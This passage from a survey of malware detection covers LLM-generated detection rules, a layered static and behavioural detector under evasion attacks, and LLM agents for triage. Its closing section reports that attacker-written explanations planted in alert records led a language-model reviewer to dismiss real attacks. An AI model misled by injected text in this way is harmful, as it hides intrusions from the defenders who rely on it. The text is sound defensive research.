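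This is probably because malware authors change their files more often than their methods. A new family's files may be unlike any in the training data, but the malware may still conceal itself in the same way as an older family. The rules can detect that shared behaviour without retraining.

Gemini's training data might have included information about malware from 2019 and 2020, which would have made the test easier. Saul and colleagues checked this by making new rules from 4,307 samples first seen in 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. These rules detected 93.9% of another 589 samples from the same year, nearly the same rate as before. The check included no new benign programs, so it did not measure the false-positive rate for 2026.

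The group did not test deliberate evasion of the rules. It argues that malware authors would find it much harder to change behaviour than to change a file, an assumption that the mimicry ransomware called into question. The group also discarded every rule that flagged a benign training program, so no remaining rule could match malware that produced the same report as one of those programs.

Most of the malware that the rules missed had produced short reports because it had either detected the sandbox or crashed. Trident also needs a sandbox report for every program, which can take five minutes or more to produce, so it is better suited to analysing files centrally than to stopping a program already running on someone's computer. Its results on sandbox reports may not carry over to endpoint traces.

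### A detector with three layers

Trident shows that static and behavioural features can make up for each other's weaknesses on ordinary malware. Ponte and colleagues tested a layered system under attack. Their study, published in September 2026, used Obelisk, a Windows detector modelled on what antivirus companies disclose about their products.

Its first layer has 236 signatures of known malware and a list of known harmless files. The next layer is a set of decision trees that examines static features. The last is Nebula, which analyses reports from an emulator that imitates Windows instead of running a complete copy of it.

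In the standard version, Nebula receives every program that the first two layers do not recognise as malware or as a known harmless file. This is slow, because most programs are harmless and each emulation takes about eight seconds. The average decision took at least four seconds, and preparing the data and training the system took more than 100 hours.

Faster versions also let the static layer clear programs. A program with a very low score passes as benign, one with a very high score triggers the alarm, and only those in between are emulated. With the widest limits, programs that scored below about 0.04 never reached the behavioural layer, which cut the time per decision to roughly a tenth. The group also trained Nebula on just the doubtful cases, 3,373 reports instead of 67,611, and this version still detected about 96% of ordinary malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

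Sending more programs to the behavioural layer lowered ordinary detection because Nebula was less accurate than the static classifier. An extra layer that adds new information can therefore still make the system worse if its verdict replaces a more accurate one.

Ponte and colleagues then altered the files of 700 malware samples without changing their behaviour when run. The standard version resisted these attacks best in almost every test. Its signatures stopped about 75% of the altered files when the attacker did not know the signatures, but only about 25% when the attacker did. In the fastest-trained version, the behavioural layer stopped almost none of the files that had got past the first two layers. Some attacks did not need to get past the behavioural layer, because a low enough static score was sufficient.

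| What the group changed | Benefit | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Static layer may clear programs | About ten times faster decisions | Evading the static layer can be enough |
| Behavioural layer trains on doubtful cases only | Much less emulation before training | Behavioural layer adds little or no protection |

The alterations should not have changed the malware's behaviour, so Nebula's misses look like ordinary classification errors, made worse by a small training set. They give no evidence that its features are vulnerable. The group did not attack the behavioural layer, partly because it found no stable public tools for doing so. Its results therefore can't show whether the other layers would stop malware that imitates benign behaviour.

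The attacks also slowed the detector, because files that passed the static layer with a doubtful score needed emulation. A defender who saves time by emulating only a few programs has to allow for this extra work.

### When another layer adds features

Layered detection is one reply to the argument about feature vulnerability, because malware that matches benign programs on one set of features may still differ from them on another. If one layer measures φ₁ and another measures φ₂, two programs a and b are indistinguishable to the system only if φ₁(a) = φ₁(b) and φ₂(a) = φ₂(b). For example, ransomware that disguises its processes may still leave encrypted files, which a layer that checks file contents could detect.

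If both layers use the same feature vector, however, the second is another classifier with no new features. It may still correct mistakes in the first, as the vote among nine recurrent networks did. Trident has both kinds of layer. Its decision trees add static features to the behavioural ones, while its rules and language model work from the same sandbox report.

How a system combines its layers matters as much as how many it has. Malware that does nothing in a sandbox leaves a nearly empty report. No rule matches it, and the language model may well classify the program as benign too, so the two layers outvote the decision trees even when the trees are correct. ShieldFS had a similar weakness because it used its system-wide model only to break ties. Raising an alarm when any layer detects malware avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

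Even a mediocre behavioural detector can be worth having as a last layer. If earlier layers stop 95% of malware, a behavioural detector that catches 49% of the rest brings the total to about 97.5%. But if an attacker designs malware to pass the earlier layers, only the behavioural detector is left to stop it, and the 49% rate was measured on malware that did not try to evade that detector.

A system can also gain information by connecting signals it already has. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network and compared ways of combining warnings from its different systems. Passing suspicion along the links between people, computers and services raised detection of attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%, at no more than ten false alarms a day. The signals were the same, but grouping them differently preserved connections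 that a separate score for each person or computer would have lost, much as file totals did for ransomware.

### When a stronger model uses more of the trace

A stronger model may help because it can use information that older detectors had to discard. But even a strong language model could not distinguish the invented backup program from the one that steals letters if it received only the vector (3, 1, 1, 1). If it received the full trace, with the file names and the archive's destination, it might recognise the office backup server and flag the stranger's server as suspicious.

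General knowledge of software improves the classifier without adding a measurement. For instance, it can stop a model from treating Spotify as a sign of malware. This reduces errors caused by poor training data, but it does not help the classifier distinguish programs whose traces are identical.

Trident's results do not fully separate these effects. Neurlux did slightly better than the rules with the language model for the first six months and worse for the last six, which suggests that the rules relied on more durable signs of malware. But Neurlux received only some parts of each sandbox report, whereas Gemini received all the behavioural information. The rules also came from a model with far more general knowledge. Either difference could explain why the rules lasted better.

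A language model can also gather evidence that traces do not contain. In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced an agent that examines a program's code step by step, using tools that translate machine instructions into a more readable form. The agent can also use sandboxes, and Microsoft says it will use the agent in Defender. Examining the code adds features because code can reveal actions that a program did not perform during a particular run.

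Even so, the agent struggled with nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated tools could not classify. It found 26% of the malware and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign files. Of the files it flagged, 89% were malicious, but these figures imply that roughly half of the whole set was malicious. If only one in ten files had been, the same error rates would have made about 58% of its alarms false.

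Giving a language model more text to read also gives attackers more ways to mislead it. File names, descriptions and other text in a record may come from the attacker, and the model can treat it as true. In Canale's simulation, a language model reviewed alerts at the end of the chain and removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. When attackers added harmless-sounding explanations to the record, it dismissed more attacks.

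Canale limited this damage with fixed rules that sent high-risk alerts to human analysts, whatever the model concluded. With these rules, a complete system using Gemini 4 kept 61% of the attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left for it to judge. In three new simulations, the system kept 57% of the attacks, and the model dismissed four. The system detected only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it.
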